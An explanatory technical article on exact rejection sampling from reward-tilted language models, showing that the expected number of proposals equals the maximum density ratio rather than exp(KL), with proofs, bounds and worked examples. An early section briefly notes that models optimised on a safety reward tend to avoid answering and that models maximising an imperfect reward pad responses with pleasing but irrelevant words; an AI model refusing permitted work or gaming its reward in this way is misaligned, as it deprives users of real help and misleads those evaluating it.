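# The acceptance rate of exact rejection sampling from reward-tilted language models

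## Tilted distributions, rejection sampling and two measures of distance

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and each run produces one response drawn according to those probabilities. Developers often want the draws to favour responses with a high reward, which is a score given by a second model or an automatic check. One standard way is to multiply each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The original model is called the base model, and the reweighted version is called the tilted distribution.

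Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution without any retraining. The base model proposes responses, and the sampler keeps or discards each one by a random rule. Discarded proposals waste computation. Their number depends on how far the tilted distribution is from the base model, and two common measures of that distance can differ greatly.

### The tilted distribution

For a fixed prompt, write π_ref(y) for the probability that the base model gives to response y, and r(y) for the reward of y. The tilted distribution is

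π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The number β, the temperature, sets how much the reward counts, and its inverse λ = 1/β is the tilt strength. The normaliser Z is the average of exp(r/β) over base-model responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe the two extremes. At a very high temperature the tilted distribution is the base model again, and as the temperature falls to zero all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. (Papers disagree about the letter. Some write α, η or λ for the temperature, and some write β for its inverse.)

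The table shows the base probabilities and rewards of a model with only three possible responses, A, B and C. At temperature 1, the normaliser is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 2.718 + 0.01 × 7.389 = 1.219. Dividing each term in this sum by 1.219 gives the last column.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.739 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.201 |
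| C | 0.01 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.061 |

The tilt makes C about six times as likely as before, yet A remains by far the most common response.

The exponential form comes from an objective that many reinforcement learning methods for language models share. They train a model π to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward over draws from π. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same draws. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a penalty is necessary because a model that maximises only a safety reward tends to avoid answering, and a model that maximises an imperfect reward often fills its responses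 with pleasing but irrelevant words.

Three lines show that the tilted distribution maximises J. Solve the definition of π_β for the reward, substitute the result into J, and collect the logarithms:

r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

J(π) = β log Z + β E_π[log(π_β/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)]

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term in the last line does not depend on π, and the second is zero at π = π_β and negative everywhere else. Any other model therefore scores below the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. Xiong and colleagues also state this result as a lemma. In the three-response example, the base model scores J = 0.11, its average reward. A model that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 100 = 4.61, for a score of −2.61. The tilted distribution scores log 1.219 = 0.198, higher than any other distribution over A, B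 and C.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues (2022) with pointing this out for language models, and traces the formula to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975).

If the optimum has a formula, one can try to sample from it directly, without training. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes this approach as test-time alignment. The base model stays fixed, and extra computation during generation steers the output towards high reward. Such methods avoid the computation needed for reinforcement learning and are easy to adapt when developers revise the reward. Liu and colleagues instead wanted samples from the tilted distribution as training data, because a model that learns from pairs of responses estimates the optimum best when the pairs come from the optimum itself.

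### Von Neumann's procedure

In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, first printed in 1951, John von Neumann (1961) described how to draw random numbers with a non-uniform density f. One chooses a scaling factor a small enough that a·f(x) never exceeds 1, then draws two uniform random numbers X and Y. One accepts X if Y is at most a·f(X), and otherwise starts again with a new pair. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) call this the first formal solution to the general problem of turning samples from one distribution into a sample from another.

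For a language model, the base model supplies the candidates and exp(r/β) takes the place of f. The scaling factor is exp(−r_max/β), where r_max, the largest reward, is the smallest number that the reward exceeds with probability zero under the base model. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Compute its reward r(y) and the acceptance probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which lies between 0 and 1.
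3. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. If u is at most the acceptance probability, output y and stop. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

In the example, r_max is 2, so the sampler keeps A with probability exp(−2) = 0.135, B with probability exp(−1) = 0.368, and C always.

The output has exactly the tilted distribution. A single round proposes y and keeps it with probability π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(−r_max/β), which is π_β(y) times a constant that does not depend on y. Each y therefore appears among the kept responses with frequency π_β(y). Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) state the rule in this form in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* and describe it as folklore.

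The four steps do not use Z, which is an average over every response the base model could give and which nobody can compute for a real language model. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) note in *Uniform Race* that rejection sampling in general can use unnormalised weights, provided that it has a valid upper bound on them. The sampler also does not need the numerical value of π_ref(y). It only has to draw from the base model and score the result, so the same procedure works for image generators whose output probabilities are intractable.

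The remaining requirement is the value of r_max. Using a larger number still gives exact samples, but it wastes proposals by lowering every acceptance probability by the same factor. With a smaller number, the formula in step 2 exceeds 1 for some responses. If the sampler treats those values as 1, it accepts the highest-reward responses too rarely relative to the rest, and its output no longer follows the tilted distribution.

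### The other meaning of "rejection sampling"

Much of the literature on language models uses "rejection sampling" to mean a different algorithm, best-of-N selection, which draws a fixed number N of responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues note that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, including the report on Meta's Llama 2 models, usually use the term for this algorithm or for the variant that returns the top few responses. Xiong and colleagues record the related term "rejection sampling finetuning", which means training a model repeatedly on best-of-N outputs.

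Best-of-N always uses exactly N samples, always returns an output and doesn't require knowing r_max. But its outputs don't follow the tilted distribution. With N = 3 in the example, the output is A with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, B with probability 0.241 and C with probability 0.030. A's probability is close to its tilted value, but C's is about half what it should be. With N = 6, C's probability rises to 0.059, which is about right, but A's drops to 0.531, which is far too low. No choice of N reproduces the tilted probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061.

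The mismatch arises because best-of-N depends only on how the rewards rank. If the reward of C were 20 instead of 2, the tilted distribution would give C nearly all the probability, but the best-of-3 distribution would not change. Anil and colleagues give a formula for the case where rewards have a continuous distribution. Best-of-N is then a tilt of the base model with (N − 1) log F(r) in place of r/β, where F(r) is the share of base-model responses whose reward is at most r.

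The two expressions agree up to a constant only if the distance of the reward below its maximum follows an exponential distribution whose scale matches N and β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out this condition. Softened versions of best-of-N come closer to the tilt for general rewards. According to *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), soft best-of-N samples approximately from an exponentially tilted distribution. Von Neumann's procedure samples from such a distribution exactly, and from here on, unqualified "rejection sampling" means his procedure.

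According to Anil and colleagues, the exact sampler is well known to be inefficient because the temperature is often low in practice, which makes acceptance rare. They say this is why practitioners turn to best-of-N. Von Neumann had already tied the efficiency of rejection sampling to the average value of f divided by its maximum.

### From the average ratio to the largest

Every measure of distance that matters for the cost starts from the density ratio, the tilted probability of a response divided by its base probability:

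w(y) = π_β(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

In the example, w is 0.821 for A, 2.23 for B and 6.06 for C. A ratio above 1 means that the base model gives the response a lower probability than the target distribution does.

The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is the average of log w over tilted responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Since log w(y) is r(y)/β − log Z, the divergence equals the average reward over tilted responses divided by β, minus log Z. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also derives this identity. For the three responses, the divergence is 0.322 − 0.198 = 0.124, and exp(KL) is 1.13. Response C has by far the largest ratio, but its weight in the average is only 0.061, and A's log ratio is negative, which offsets more than half of what B and C contribute.

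Rényi divergences generalise KL by giving large ratios more influence. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, by a formula that for the tilted distribution reads

D_α(π_β ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ_y π_β(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α).

The sum equals the average of w^(α−1) over tilted responses. At order 2 it is the plain average of w. At higher orders the powers magnify the largest ratio until it dominates the sum. As α approaches 1 from below, D_α tends to the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it tends to

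D_∞(π_β ‖ π_ref) = log M, where M = exp(r_max/β)/Z.

M, the maximum density ratio, is the largest value of w, leaving aside responses of total probability zero. (Block and Polyanskiy write D_∞ for M itself, without the logarithm.)

| Order α | D_α in the example | exp(D_α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.124 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.352 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 1.491 | 4.44 |
| ∞ | 1.802 | 6.06 |

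Van Erven and Harremoës prove that, for any pair of distributions, the divergence never falls as the order rises, so exp(KL) never exceeds M. They also show that a finite divergence stays the same at every order only when the first distribution is the second conditioned on some event. A pass/fail filter meets this condition. If 1% of base-model responses pass a test and the target is the base model restricted to those, then w is 100 for every passing response, and KL and D_∞ both equal log 100. A tilt by finite rewards never removes a response, so exp(KL) is strictly smaller than M unless the reward is constant.

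Total variation distance measures the error of approximate samplers. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. In the example, the distance between the base model and the tilted distribution is 0.161, which is the difference in the probability of response A. Van Erven and Harremoës define the distance to be twice as large.

For the three responses, the expected number of proposals per exact sample is the maximum density ratio, M = 6.06, so the sampler discards about five proposals for each one it keeps. The exponential of the KL divergence, the quantity in the training objective, is only 1.13, which would mean discarding about one proposal for every eight kept. exp(KL) gives the right count for a pass/fail filter, but it is too low here.

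## Proofs that the maximum density ratio sets the cost

In the three-response example, the average of 6.06 proposals equals M. A short proof shows that von Neumann's procedure needs M proposals on average for every base model and every reward. A second proof shows that no exact sampler can achieve a lower average with the same independent proposals.

### How many proposals the sampler draws

Von Neumann's procedure is exact because one round proposes and keeps each response y with probability π_β(y) times a constant. The constant is 1/M, since the acceptance probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) equals w(y)/M:

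π_ref(y) × w(y)/M = π_β(y)/M.

Adding these terms over all responses gives 1/M, since the tilted probabilities sum to one. That total is the acceptance rate.

In the example, A contributes 0.122 to the acceptance rate, B contributes 0.033 and C contributes 0.010. The total is 0.165, or 1/6.06.

The rounds are independent and have the same acceptance rate, so the number of proposals K follows a geometric distribution:

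P(K = k) = (1 − 1/M)^(k−1) × 1/M.

The number of proposals in a run has mean M and standard deviation √(M(M − 1)), which is just below M, so run lengths vary a lot. In the example, M is 6.06 and the standard deviation is 5.54. About half of all runs there finish within four proposals, but a sampler that has already rejected twenty still needs another 6.06 on average, because earlier rejections do not change the probability of acceptance. The number of proposals is also independent of which response is accepted.

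The probability that N proposals all fail is (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most exp(−N/M). M log(1/δ) proposals are therefore enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. A 99% chance of success takes about 4.6 M proposals. In the example, the formula gives 28 proposals, and the exact requirement is 26.

### A lower bound for exact samplers

Von Neumann's rule treats each proposal separately and uses the same acceptance probabilities in every round. A sampler could instead take earlier proposals into account, or accept more readily in early rounds than in later ones. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove that such changes do not lower the average number of proposals.

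Goc and Flamich's theorem covers any sampler that examines independent base-model responses y_1, y_2, … in order, decides when to stop based on the responses seen so far and possibly its own random numbers, and outputs the last response it examined. If the output has exactly the tilted distribution, the mean number of proposals E[K] is at least M. Goc and Flamich write this bound as 2 to the power D_∞ because they measure divergences in bits; with D_∞ in nats, M = exp(D_∞).

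For the proof, take any set S of responses that the base model can produce, and write π_β(S) and π_ref(S) for its total probability under the target and under the base model. Then

π_β(S) = Σ_k P(K = k and y_k is in S)

≤ Σ_k P(K ≥ k and y_k is in S)

= Σ_k P(K ≥ k) π_ref(S)

= E[K] π_ref(S).

The first line adds up the ways in which the sampler can output a member of S. The second also counts members of S that the sampler examines but rejects. The third holds because the sampler decides whether to continue to round k before it examines y_k, so reaching round k is independent of whether y_k is in S. The last holds because the probabilities P(K ≥ k) sum to the mean of K.

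It follows that E[K] is at least π_β(S)/π_ref(S) for every set S. For any c < M, let S be the set of responses whose density ratio exceeds c. Then E[K] is at least c, and letting c approach M proves the theorem. If M is infinite, E[K] is infinite for every sampler of this kind.

The quantity E[K] π_ref(S) is the average number of members of S that the sampler draws in a run. The sampler can only output a response it has drawn, so on average it must draw members of S at least as often as it has to output them. Response C makes up 1% of proposals but 6.06% of the required outputs, so a run must average at least 6.06 proposals. The same argument gives a minimum of 2.23 for B and less than one for A. The set with the largest ratio of required outputs to proposals therefore determines the average number of proposals needed.

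That set can be very small. Suppose the base model produces a certain kind of response once in a million draws and the target requires it once in a hundred. Every exact sampler then needs at least 10,000 proposals on average, although 99% of its outputs are of other kinds. The KL divergence is 0.082, and exp(KL) is only 1.09. The average is this high because the sampler has no advance information about which runs should end in the rare response. Shin and colleagues use the same reasoning for a fixed number of proposals, N. If the target puts its probability on a response that the base model gives with probability 1/M, all N proposals miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, and no algorithm can then return it.

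The proof also shows that a sampler attains the bound if it stops every time it draws a member of S. Von Neumann's rule does this because it always accepts a response with the largest reward.

### Samplers that look ahead

The bound also holds for samplers that can go back to an earlier proposal. Devevey, Fawzi and colleagues had already proved this in 2022 in *On Rejection Sampling in Lyubashevsky’s Signature Scheme*. They studied a digital signature method that uses rejection sampling to keep its signatures from revealing the secret key, and wanted to know whether another sampling strategy could produce signatures faster. They prove that a sampler that may return any proposal it has examined, and stops with probability one, still examines at least M proposals on average. Goc and Flamich prove the same extension in an appendix. The argument barely changes, because a sampler that returns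 proposal k must have examined at least k proposals.

A* coding is a sampler of this type. It pairs the proposals with an increasing sequence of random times T_1, T_2, …, separated by independent exponential gaps of mean 1, and returns the proposal with the smallest ratio T_i/w(y_i). Since w never exceeds M, the search can stop once T_i/M exceeds the smallest ratio found so far. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, note that the number of proposals it must examine is geometric with mean M, as in von Neumann's procedure.

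The position of the returned response can be much smaller than the number of proposals examined. *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (Hill, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) gives a formula for the distribution of this position. In the three-response example, the formula gives an average position of 1.56, but the sampler examines 6.06 proposals on average because it has to rule out a better candidate later in the sequence. Goc and Flamich only conjecture the lower bound for the most general class of look-ahead samplers, which Harsha and colleagues defined in 2007.

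Liu and Verdú proved an asymptotic version in 2018. They considered samplers that draw blocks of n independent samples, using blocks of n independent base draws as proposals, as n grows. Hill and colleagues restate the result for the average of K^α, where K is the position of the returned block and α is between 0 and 1. Under some regularity conditions, this average grows like exp(αn D_{1/(1−α)}) for samplers that output the last block they examine, and like exp(αn D_{1+α}) for the best samplers that look ahead.

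As α approaches 1, the order of the first divergence goes to infinity and the order of the second goes to 2. The corresponding averages grow like M^n and exp(n D_2). For ten copies of the three-response example, M^n is about 67 million, but exp(n D_2) is about 34. Goc and Flamich's theorem holds for every pair of distributions, without taking a limit.

### The earlier bound in terms of KL

*Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (Agustsson and Theis, 2020) proves a weaker result than Goc and Flamich attribute to it. They present their theorem as a tighter version of that result, which they describe as a proof that the running time of any general-purpose method must grow at least like exp(KL). The 2020 lemma concerns an algorithm that receives a description of an arbitrary target and unlimited proposals, and whose output may differ from the target by up to 1/12 in total variation distance.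 No such algorithm runs in time polynomial in the KL divergence unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. The lemma does not rule out a running time of exp(√KL), because that grows faster than any polynomial.

The proof uses restricted Boltzmann machines, a family of distributions over strings of m binary digits, and takes uniformly random strings as proposals, so the KL divergence is at most m bits. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the KL divergence would therefore also run in time polynomial in m. Long and Servedio had already shown that sampling from these machines in polynomial time is impossible unless RP = NP. Flamich and Wells strengthened the lemma, showing under the same assumption that a running time polynomial in log M is also impossible.

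These results concern computing time for the hardest targets. Goc and Flamich count proposals for each target and don't rely on an unproved assumption. Their theorem also implies that the mean number of proposals is at least exp(KL), but that bound is too low except for targets such as the pass/fail filter.

### Greedy rejection sampling

KL does measure how much communication exact sampling requires. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an endless list of base-model responses, but only the sender knows the target distribution. The sender runs a sampler down the list and transmits the position of the response it accepts. The receiver looks up that position and obtains an exact sample from the target. Researchers call this channel simulation and use it in data compression, where the aim is to encode the position in few bits.

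Harsha and colleagues designed greedy rejection sampling for this purpose, and the blog post *Sampling one distribution out of another* explains the procedure. Each response has a quota equal to its target probability. The sampler accepts a proposed response outright if the response's total probability of being the output, summed over the rounds so far, would stay within its quota. In the first round where outright acceptance would exceed the quota, the sampler accepts with just enough probability to fill it. It rejects that response in every later round.

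In the first round of the three-response example, the sampler accepts B or C whenever it is proposed and accepts A with probability 0.82, which fills A's quota. In 83.9% of runs, the sampler stops in this round. In later rounds it rejects A and accepts B and C, until B's quota is full in round 15. About 3.8% of runs continue past round 15, and they can end only with C. Since C appears once in a hundred proposals, these runs need another 100 proposals on average.

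| | Von Neumann's procedure | Greedy rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stop at the first proposal | 16.5% | 83.9% |
| Mean number of proposals | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| Runs that need more than 100 proposals | 1 in 67 million | 1.6% |
| Average of log K | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of K, in nats | 2.71 | 1.06 |

The two means are equal because both samplers accept C whenever they draw it, which is the condition for attaining the lower bound. The greedy sampler shortens most runs and makes a few of them very long. This lowers the entropy of K, which is within one bit of the average length of an ideal code for the position.

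The average of log K, where K is the accepted position, is at most KL + 2. To see this, let s_k be the probability that the sampler reaches round k. If it accepts y in round k, it would have accepted y outright in any of the k − 1 earlier rounds, and each of those rounds used up at least s_k π_ref(y) of y's quota, π_β(y). So k − 1 is at most w(y)/s_k. Taking logarithms and averaging over outputs turns log w into the KL divergence. The factor 1/s_k adds at most one nat to the average, and replacing k − 1 with k adds at most one more.

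Converted to nats, Goc and Flamich's bounds put the entropy of the greedy sampler's position between KL and KL + log(1 + 1.44 KL) + 2.01. For a divergence of 50 nats, encoding the position takes between 50 and about 56.3 nats.

This is one source of the confusion between exp(KL) and M. A count can average far more than exp(KL) even when its logarithm averages about KL, because an average of logarithms gives little weight to rare, very long runs. In the one-in-a-million case above, the greedy sampler accepts its first proposal 99% of the time and otherwise needs about a million more. The average of log K is 0.13, but the average of K is 10,000. Devevey and colleagues state that the lowest possible average of log K is about the KL divergence and that the lowest possible average of K is M.

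Greedy sampling is also impractical for language models. It needs the exact value of w, which requires the normaliser Z, and it has to sum over every possible response in each round to update the quotas. Von Neumann's procedure and A* coding need only the rewards and r_max.

### What the lower bound does not cover

The theorem assumes that the sampler draws independent, complete responses from a fixed base model and that its output follows the target exactly. Allowing approximate output can greatly reduce the number of proposals needed. The theorem concerns the number of proposals, not the running time, so generating them in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

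M depends on which model supplies the proposals. If another model q supplies them, M is the largest value of π_β(y)/q(y). Suppose q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. M is then 1.06, and the sampler discards about one proposal in eighteen instead of five in six, but it must compute π_ref(y)/q(y) as well as the reward. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) treats the design of an efficient rejection sampler as the problem of building a proposal distribution with a small M from few evaluations of the target.

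One can also train the proposal distribution. Sharma, Kumar and Rai (2019) observe in *Refined α-Divergence Variational Inference via Rejection Sampling* that minimising D_∞, which equals log M, would minimise the expected number of iterations. They found this objective hard to optimise, so they minimised a Rényi divergence of finite order instead and then applied an approximate form of rejection sampling.

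Other samplers exploit the structure of the space they search. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), a thesis, develops branch-and-bound samplers for density ratios with a single peak and proves that they run exponentially faster than general-purpose A* sampling. These samplers narrow the search to the region that can still contain the answer, so their later proposals no longer come from the original distribution. Language models have a different structure to exploit, because they write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A sampler that compares partial responses and continues only the promising ones does not draw independent complete responses, so the lower bound does not apply to it.

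## Calculations for bounded rewards: range, temperature and the gap from exp(KL)

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, so nobody can compute M either. Both have closed forms for simple reward distributions, and these show what makes exact sampling need many proposals and when exp(KL) underestimates that number. The calculations assume that the reward has a finite upper limit r_max, since M is infinite without one.

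### The acceptance rate as an average

The acceptance rate is 1/M = Z exp(−r_max/β), and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over base-model responses. Moving the constant inside the average gives

1/M = E_ref[exp((r − r_max)/β)],

where E_ref stands for the average over base-model responses. Call r_max − r(y) the shortfall of response y. A response with no shortfall contributes 1 to the average, one that falls short by β contributes 0.37, and one that falls short by 10β contributes 0.000045. The acceptance rate therefore depends mostly on how often the base model comes within a few multiples of β of the best possible reward. If one response in a thousand comes within β of it, the acceptance rate is at least 0.00037 and the sampler needs at most about 2,700 proposals on average.

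The reward enters the formula only through the shortfall divided by β, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to drop the temperature from its notation, dividing the reward by the temperature at the start and then setting the temperature to 1. A reward range means little without the temperature, since a range of 1 is narrow at temperature 1 but wide at temperature 0.05.

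The acceptance rate tends to 1 as β grows, because every term in the average does. As β falls towards zero, the terms with a positive shortfall vanish, and the acceptance rate tends to the base probability of a response with reward r_max. In the three-response example that probability is 0.01, so M never exceeds 100. If the reward varies continuously, the probability of a reward of exactly r_max is usually zero, and M grows without limit as β falls.

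Two lower bounds on the acceptance rate need less information than the full distribution of rewards. Every term in the average is at least exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), where r_min is the smallest reward, so the acceptance rate is too. Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which gives a bound that is never weaker:

1/M ≥ exp(−(r_max − E_ref[r])/β).

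For the three responses at β = 1, the range bound on the average number of proposals is 7.39 and Jensen's bound is 6.62, while the true average, M, is 6.06. At β = 0.2, the bounds are 22,026 and 12,708, but M is only 93.9. Neither bound accounts for the base model's 1% probability of producing the best response.

The range bound also does not depend on which responses have the high rewards. Suppose A and C swap rewards, so that the most common response becomes the best one. The range is still 2, but M falls from 6.06 to 1.07 at β = 1. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* reports a similar comparison with eight responses and rewards between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution stayed fairly small when common responses had the high rewards and was much larger when rare ones did. An earlier guarantee based only on the reward range gave the same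 number in every arrangement.

Madhow and colleagues consider rewards between −B and B, after division by the temperature, and a sampler that uses B in place of r_max. The only general guarantee is then that each step of generation needs at most exp(2B) proposals on average. With original rewards between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, B is 10 and the bound is about 485 million. They conclude that exact rejection sampling is infeasible at low temperatures. That is correct as a worst case, but the sampler can need far fewer proposals if high-reward responses are common.

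A reward with only two values shows when the worst case occurs. Let the base model give the higher reward with probability p, and let all other responses fall short by Δ. Then

1/M = p + (1 − p) exp(−Δ/β).

M is at most the smaller of 1/p and exp(Δ/β), and at least half of it. The range bound, exp(Δ/β), is therefore nearly exact when the best responses are rarer than exp(−Δ/β), and far too high when they are much more common.

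A minimum of the same form appears in the harder problem of learning a good model when the reward function is unknown and can only be queried. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that, for rewards between 0 and R_max, an algorithm for this problem needs at least on the order of min(M, exp(R_max/β)) model samples. The bound holds even if the algorithm can also sample from retrained versions of the model. A large M is therefore an obstacle for learning as well as for rejection sampling.

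### The gap between log M and the KL divergence

Both log M and the KL divergence contain the term −log Z:

log M = r_max/β − log Z

KL = E_β[r]/β − log Z

Here E_β[r] is the average reward over responses from the tilted distribution. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

log M = KL + (r_max − E_β[r])/β.

The gap between log M and KL is the average amount by which responses from the tilted distribution fall short of r_max, divided by the temperature β. M is therefore exp(KL) multiplied by the exponential of this gap. If responses from the tilted distribution fall short of r_max by 10β on average, exact sampling needs about 22,000 times exp(KL) proposals per accepted sample. M is close to exp(KL) only if the average shortfall is much smaller than β.

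| Temperature β | Average tilted reward | M | exp(KL) | M / exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 1.21 | 1.001 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 2.53 | 1.02 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0.322 | 6.06 | 1.13 | 5.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 25.9 | 2.50 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.935 | 93.9 | 68.0 | 1.38 |
| limit at 0 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the three-response example, the factor is close to 1 at very high and very low temperatures and peaks at about 10 near β = 0.5. At high temperatures the average shortfall is almost 2, but dividing it by a large β makes it small. At low temperatures nearly every output is C, which has no shortfall. In between, the target has shifted enough to return C often, but it still returns A or B most of the time.

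The table also shows M rising well before exp(KL) does. This is because, as the tilt strength λ = 1/β increases, the slope of log M is r_max − E_β[r], while the slope of the KL divergence is λ times the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. For small λ, log M therefore grows in proportion to λ and the divergence in proportion to λ². At β = 10, log M is 0.19 and the divergence is 0.0006.

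Since the KL divergence is never negative, the identity also gives a lower bound on M to set beside Jensen's upper bound:

(r_max − E_β[r])/β ≤ log M ≤ (r_max − E_ref[r])/β.

At β = 1, this puts M between 5.35 and 6.62. The lower bound is too small by a factor of exp(KL). Jensen's upper bound is too large by a factor of exp(KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)), which uses the divergence in the opposite direction. Both bounds are therefore accurate when the tilt is weak, but Jensen's bound can be very loose when the tilt is strong.

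### Yes/no constraints

There is no gap between log M and the KL divergence if every response from the target has the largest reward, as with the pass/fail filter. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derived this equality for text constraints, such as requiring a particular word, and found pass rates of 0.5% or less for the base models they tested.

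A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing approaches this case as the temperature falls. With a pass rate of 1%:

| Temperature β | Outputs that pass | M | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.67 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| limit at 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

At β = 0.1, about one in 220 outputs from the tilted distribution is still a failure. Removing those failures raises the average number of proposals per accepted output by less than 0.5.

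The equality holds only if the proposals come from the base model itself. Kim and colleagues also filter the outputs of a second model, trained to pass more often. The outputs that pass have a somewhat different distribution from the exact target. Kim and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the target from the second model equals the divergence of the target from the filtered outputs plus the logarithm of the average number of proposals. The first term is positive because the filtering is not exact, so exp(KL) is an upper limit on the average number of proposals.

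### Rewards spread evenly up to the maximum

Suppose the rewards of base-model responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The acceptance rate is then

1/M = β(1 − exp(−1/β)),

which is very close to β at low temperatures. At β = 0.1, M is 10.0 and exp(KL) is 3.68. Jensen's bound allows 148 proposals and the range bound 22,026.

At low temperatures, the shortfall of a tilted response follows almost exactly an exponential distribution with mean equal to the temperature β, so M/exp(KL) tends to e ≈ 2.718 as β falls. Both M and exp(KL) grow without limit, but exp(KL) still gives the right order of magnitude for M.

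The ratio M/exp(KL) depends on how much probability the base model puts near the maximum reward. If the probability of a shortfall below s is proportional to s^k for small s, then as β approaches 0, M grows like β^(−k), the average tilted shortfall approaches kβ, and M/exp(KL) tends to e^k. A uniform reward has k = 1. The sum of ten independent uniform scores has k = 10, because the sum is near its maximum only when all ten scores are near theirs. For this sum at β = 0.1, M is about 10^10 and exp(KL) is about 456,000.

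#### Comparison with best-of-n

The density ratio of best-of-n's output distribution to the base model never exceeds n. Best-of-n can return a response only if one of the n draws produced it, which happens with probability at most n times the response's base probability. The Rényi divergence from the base model is therefore at most log n at every order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* to limit how far best-of-n can inflate unreliable rewards.

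If rewards are continuous, the ratio is exactly n F(r)^(n−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* derives, where F(r) is again the share of base-model responses with reward at most r. Its maximum is n. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is lower by almost one nat when n is large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression for general orders,

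D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)),

and this tends to log n as α grows.

Best-of-10 thus has M = 10 and exp(KL) = 4.07, close to the values for the uniform reward at β = 0.1. Devevey and colleagues proved a bound for samplers that can look back at earlier proposals, which implies that any exact sampler for the best-of-n distribution needs at least n independent proposals on average. Best-of-n uses exactly n, so no exact sampler can produce its output distribution with fewer proposals on average.

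The exponential shortfall that makes best-of-n match the tilted distribution has mean (n − 1)β. For an exponential shortfall with any mean μ, M is 1 + μ/β. Such rewards have no lower limit, so the range bound is useless, but exact sampling still needs only a modest number of proposals on average. Very bad responses increase that number almost entirely through the share of proposals they take up.

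The formulas for continuous rewards overstate both divergences if the base model often repeats responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n, widely claimed to equal the KL divergence, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. For every n, the density ratio stays below 2 and the KL divergence below log 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas the formula already gives 1.40 at n = 10.

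### One rare response with a large weight

The largest gaps come from responses that are rare under both the base model and the target. Suppose the base model gives one response probability 10^−9, and the factor exp(r/β) is a million times larger for that response than for every other response. At β = 0.1, this requires a reward advantage of 1.38.

Setting the weight of the ordinary responses to 1, the normaliser is

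Z = (1 − 10^−9) × 1 + 10^−9 × 10^6 = 1.001.

M is therefore 10^6/1.001, or about 999,000. The target returns the special response once in 1,001 draws, which gives a KL divergence of 0.0128 and an exp(KL) of 1.013.

Almost all of the computation goes into producing ordinary responses, because the sampler accepts each one with probability one in a million. A typical run discards hundreds of thousands of ordinary responses before it outputs one. Removing the special response from the target would change the probability of any event by less than 0.001, which is why samplers that allow a small error can be much faster.

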